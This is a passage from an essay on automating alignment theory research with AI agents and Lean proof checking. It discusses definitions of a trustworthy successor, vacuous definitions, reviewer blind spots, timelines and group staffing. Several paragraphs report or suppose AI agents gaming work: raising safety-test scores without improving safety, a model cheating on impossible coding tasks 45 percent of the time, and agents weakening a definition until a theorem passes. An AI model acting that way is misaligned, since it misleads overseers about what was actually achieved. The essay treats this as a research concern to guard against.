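A person can also write a definition and have AI systems search for counterexamples. For a definition of a trustworthy successor, a counterexample would be a successor that meets the definition but still changes the original goal. If the systems find one, anyone can check it.

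Judging by its mistakes, AI finds it harder to state theorems than to prove them. The Fermat agents wrote several false statements and had to correct them. But AI is now very good at proving statements that are true and precise, and this doesn't always take a large budget. Researchers at Anthropic used three personal Claude subscriptions to formalise a well-known theorem about sums of three primes in three days. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) gives instructions that let any mathematician with a subscription to a leading AI model verify their own papers.

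But a proof checker still can't tell whether a definition is the right one. When the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the Riemann proof, they checked four things:

1. The formal statement of the hypothesis is correct.
2. The code compiles.
3. The code proves exactly that statement.
4. Several independent checkers accept the proof.

Software could do most of the work on the last three. For the first, the communities relied on experts who had already vetted the statement in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. But a new definition of trust has no vetted version to compare it with.

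Even with familiar mathematics, the phrase "checked in Lean" can mislead readers. In October, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, about 45 percent of them with some Lean code, according to Xena's blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). According to a passage from the post quoted by the Mastodon user theHigherGeometer (2026), about 38 of 290 theorems with code had code that didn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI hadn't claimed that the code covered the main results, but a reader who assumed it did would have been wrong about 13 percent of the time.

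With new concepts, a worse problem is that nothing may satisfy the definition. Suppose an AI system defines a trustworthy successor by two conditions that can't both hold. Then "no trustworthy successor would poison the water supply" is a theorem simply because no trustworthy successor can exist, and Lean will accept the proof. The group should therefore ask for an example with every definition, along with a case that narrowly fails it. Agents can also help catch this problem. During the Fermat project, one noticed that a statement might be true in some cases only because nothing satisfied its assumptions. But an example shows only that something satisfies the definition, so someone still has to judge whether the definition matches what people mean by trust.

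Correcting a bad definition late can take a lot of work. *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026) warns that a rushed attempt to formalise the whole subject would more likely do lasting damage than good. On a smaller scale, a theory group may be reluctant to abandon a definition once agents have proved 500 theorems about it, although agents also make the work easier to redo.

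The last stage is application, and people can apply only what they understand. Rubinstein (2026) reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that the original proof had about 17 million lines of Lean, and that five days later Luke Sernau and colleagues used Claude to cut it to about 76,000. Explaining the proof to human readers is taking longer. Rubinstein's draft guide, which he wrote with the help of three AI systems, is 265 pages long and reduces the main step to thirteen hypotheses that it doesn't fully prove. Number theorists can already rely on the theorem without understanding its proof. But a foundational theory group mainly produces concepts for other people to use, so a proof that only a computer can read isn't enough.

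AI can also help with experiments. Resolution's founders think coding agents have been good enough for this since late 2025. A coding agent could train a few small networks and check them for something like the obstacle that stops an agent from trusting its successor. Deciding what the result implies about a real AI system still takes judgement.

### Whether proofs filter out false progress

Resolution's founders argue that theory suits automation better than purely experimental alignment research does. An AI agent told to improve a score on a safety test may find a way to raise the score without making anything safer. A false theorem can't have a valid proof, so it is harder to mistake for progress. The founders write that "a proof is worth a thousand experiments" and that even an informal near-proof is worth hundreds. Experiments then provide a second check, because a correct theorem may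 still lead to a wrong prediction about a real network. They acknowledge that their theorems will describe toy versions of AI systems, so another experiment could always add something.

Proof checking helps less as a filter when there are too many true theorems. Suppose agents propose 1,000 theorems a month, of which 300 are true, and 10 of those concern a definition worth having. If the agents can prove all the true ones, the proof checker removes the other 700. That raises the useful share from 1 percent to just over 3 percent, but each member of a group of five still has to review 60 theorems, using research taste to find the useful ones.

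Much of the best case against automating alignment comes from people trying to do it. Geoffrey Irving and Jacob Pfau, who both helped to found Resolution, co-wrote *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026). The paper distinguishes crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem, where experts agree on what counts as success, from fuzzy ones, where reasonable experts may disagree. Its main concern is fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is systematically wrong, including deciding which lines of research to pursue. Nineteenth-century physicists, for instance, widely accepted that light travelled through an invisible medium, the aether, until experiments and a better theory led them to abandon the idea.

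Bowkis and colleagues think that such errors will be harder to spot in AI research than in human research. Training rewards work that people approve of, so the remaining mistakes will tend to be ones that people miss. AI systems may also make mistakes that no human would think to look for. Copies of one model share blind spots, so having several of them review a result may achieve less than it seems to.

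Suppose each reviewer misses half of all errors. If five reviewers err independently, all five will miss only about 3 percent. But if every copy of a model misses the same fifth of all errors, five copies will all miss about 21 percent, even though each still misses only half by itself. Resolution plans to have models from different families check one another, which should help if their blind spots differ. The Fermat project gives some reason for optimism even about copies, since one Claude agent caught the false lemma that another had approved. However, that agent could refute the lemma by computing a counterexample, and nobody can refute a bad definition of trust as cleanly.

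An automated group could also repeat Rashevsky's mistake much faster. If training rewards agents for finished proofs, they may learn to choose whichever definition makes the proof easiest. Linderstrøm-Lang found Rashevsky doing the same. Bowkis and colleagues cite tests in which Claude Opus 4.7, a model from the spring of 2026, tried to cheat on impossible coding tasks 45 percent of the time. An agent that weakened a definition until it could prove the theorem would be cheating in a similar way.

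Their argument is mainly about deciding whether a new AI system is safe to deploy, where one overconfident answer could be catastrophic. A theory group usually has more room for error, because it can replace a poor definition later if nobody has relied on it in the meantime. The argument therefore matters most when someone offers the group's theorems as evidence that a particular system is safe. For everyday research, Resolution's case seems stronger, as long as people check the definitions.

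Gillen isn't sure how much AI will help his team, and before joining Resolution he worried that its focus on automation might speed up AI progress in general. His best guess is that Resolution will only make good use of models' existing abilities and avoid research that might improve their general abilities. But its founders also want to collect data from human experts to give models better research taste. That plan is hard to reconcile with Gillen's guess, because better taste would help with almost any research, including research on more powerful AI. A small group can largely avoid this problem by using commercially available models and keeping its working notes out of their training data.

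### What the people would do all day

A made-up example shows how automation might change a two-year project. Under its assumptions, AI greatly reduces the time spent on proofs and somewhat reduces the time spent searching for a definition, but checking takes longer because there is more to check.

| Stage | Months without AI | Months with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Notice the confusion | 3 | 3 |
| Propose a definition | 6 | 4 |
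| State the theorem | 1 | 1 |
| Prove it | 9 | 1 |
| Check that it captures the idea | 1 | 3 |
| Apply it | 4 | 2 |
| Total | 24 | 14 |

The proof takes a ninth of the time it did, but the project as a whole is only 1.7 times as fast. Work other than proving and applying now takes 79 percent of the time, up from 46 percent. The group therefore has little reason to hire someone whose main strength is finishing difficult proofs. It should look for people who can tell when a definition is wrong, and preferably people who would object for different reasons. A logician and someone who trains networks are still a good combination for this. They all need to read proofs well, because a surprising step is often the first sign that a definition permits something nobody intended.

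New researchers have usually developed taste by proving things. Resolution's founders recognise that their preference for experienced staff could hurt younger researchers, and that new ideas become more valuable as automation improves. A group that takes on beginners should have them prove some theorems themselves, even when an agent could prove them in an afternoon.

The research manager's job grows as well. Peng's instructions about what to finish first resemble those a research manager gives people, and Prove2Me's map served the same purpose as good project notes. In a theory group, the manager would keep a similar map of open questions, decide how much computing each one gets, and make sure a person reads the results. This could easily turn the half-time job that suits a group of five into a full-time one.

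It is harder to drop a hopeless definition when AI agents can keep proving theorems about it for very little money. Such a definition used to take up a year of a theorist's time, which gave everyone a reason to stop. People still spend hours reading what the agents prove, so the manager should ration reading time more strictly than computing. A line of work might get four hours of the group's attention a week, however many theorems its agents produce.

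Deadlines for proofs also need to be much shorter. On the fifth morning of the Fermat project, the agents' shared plan allowed one to three weeks for the rest of one major argument, but they finished it that evening. Another step they had expected to take weeks took two hours and sixteen minutes. The manager can still review definitions every three months, but should look at the proofs every few days.

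It isn't clear whether five people with a large computing budget are still a small group. Citation studies don't answer this, because they count the names on a paper, and a mathematician who directs 60 agents may still publish alone. It is more helpful to count the pairs within the group. Five people and 50 agents make 1,485 pairs, and if all of them had to keep up with one another, the group would have the problems of a large organisation. The first attempts on Fermat's theorem went wrong in a similar way. A shared map removes most of that burden, because each agent only has to consult the map.

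But Heinze and colleagues also liked small groups because their leaders still did research. Someone who spends the whole week reviewing agents' work is doing the job of a large laboratory's director. Bowkis and colleagues expect that when automation is further along, human researchers will resemble a funding body that evaluates the results of a grant. A group of five keeps the advantage of being small only while its members still work on definitions themselves. A simple precaution is to give each member at least two days a week free from directing or reviewing agents.

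### If superintelligence comes first

Gillen's team thinks its work is unlikely to be very useful if superintelligence arrives soon. Automation may not shorten the work enough to change that. Suppose the theory would take fifteen years without AI and superintelligence is five years away. At the rate in the table, automation would cut the fifteen years to nearly nine. Even if proving and applying took no time, the other stages would take almost seven years.

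Automation would have to speed up the search for definitions much more than the table assumes. It might, because quicker proofs let theorists find out sooner when a definition leads nowhere. If AI cut the time needed to test an idea from two years to six months, theorists could try much stranger ideas. In the funding example based on Manso's model, an idea would then need only a 14 percent chance of success to be worth trying on a two-year grant, down from 40 percent.

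Unfortunately, AI also speeds up the development of AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", including improving AI. Building more capable systems involves many more such tests than finding a definition of trust does. If this means superintelligence is two and a half years away instead of five, the group will have done 29 percent of its work when superintelligence arrives. If neither the group's work nor AI development were automated, the group would have done 33 percent.

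A slowdown would change this more than faster proofs would. If governments or companies delayed superintelligence by five years and researchers kept their AI tools, the group would have seven and a half years for work that takes just under nine. That fits Gillen's view that delaying the race matters more than technical research. It is also a reason to fund the research now, because a group that starts only when a slowdown begins will spend part of it recruiting and learning the subject. But a theory group can do little to bring about a slowdown, so this reply depends on other people achieving one.

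Third, Resolution's founders reply that people may be able to use partial ideas early, for instance by combining them with other alignment methods in existing language models. Partial progress in one area could then fill a gap in another, so neither theory would have to be finished. They don't give an example of this working in agent foundations, and for now it is a hope. A group can improve its chances by choosing problems whose early results would be useful on their own. For the problem of trusting a successor, that could mean testing in the first year whether anything like the obstacle appears when today's models help to train new ones.
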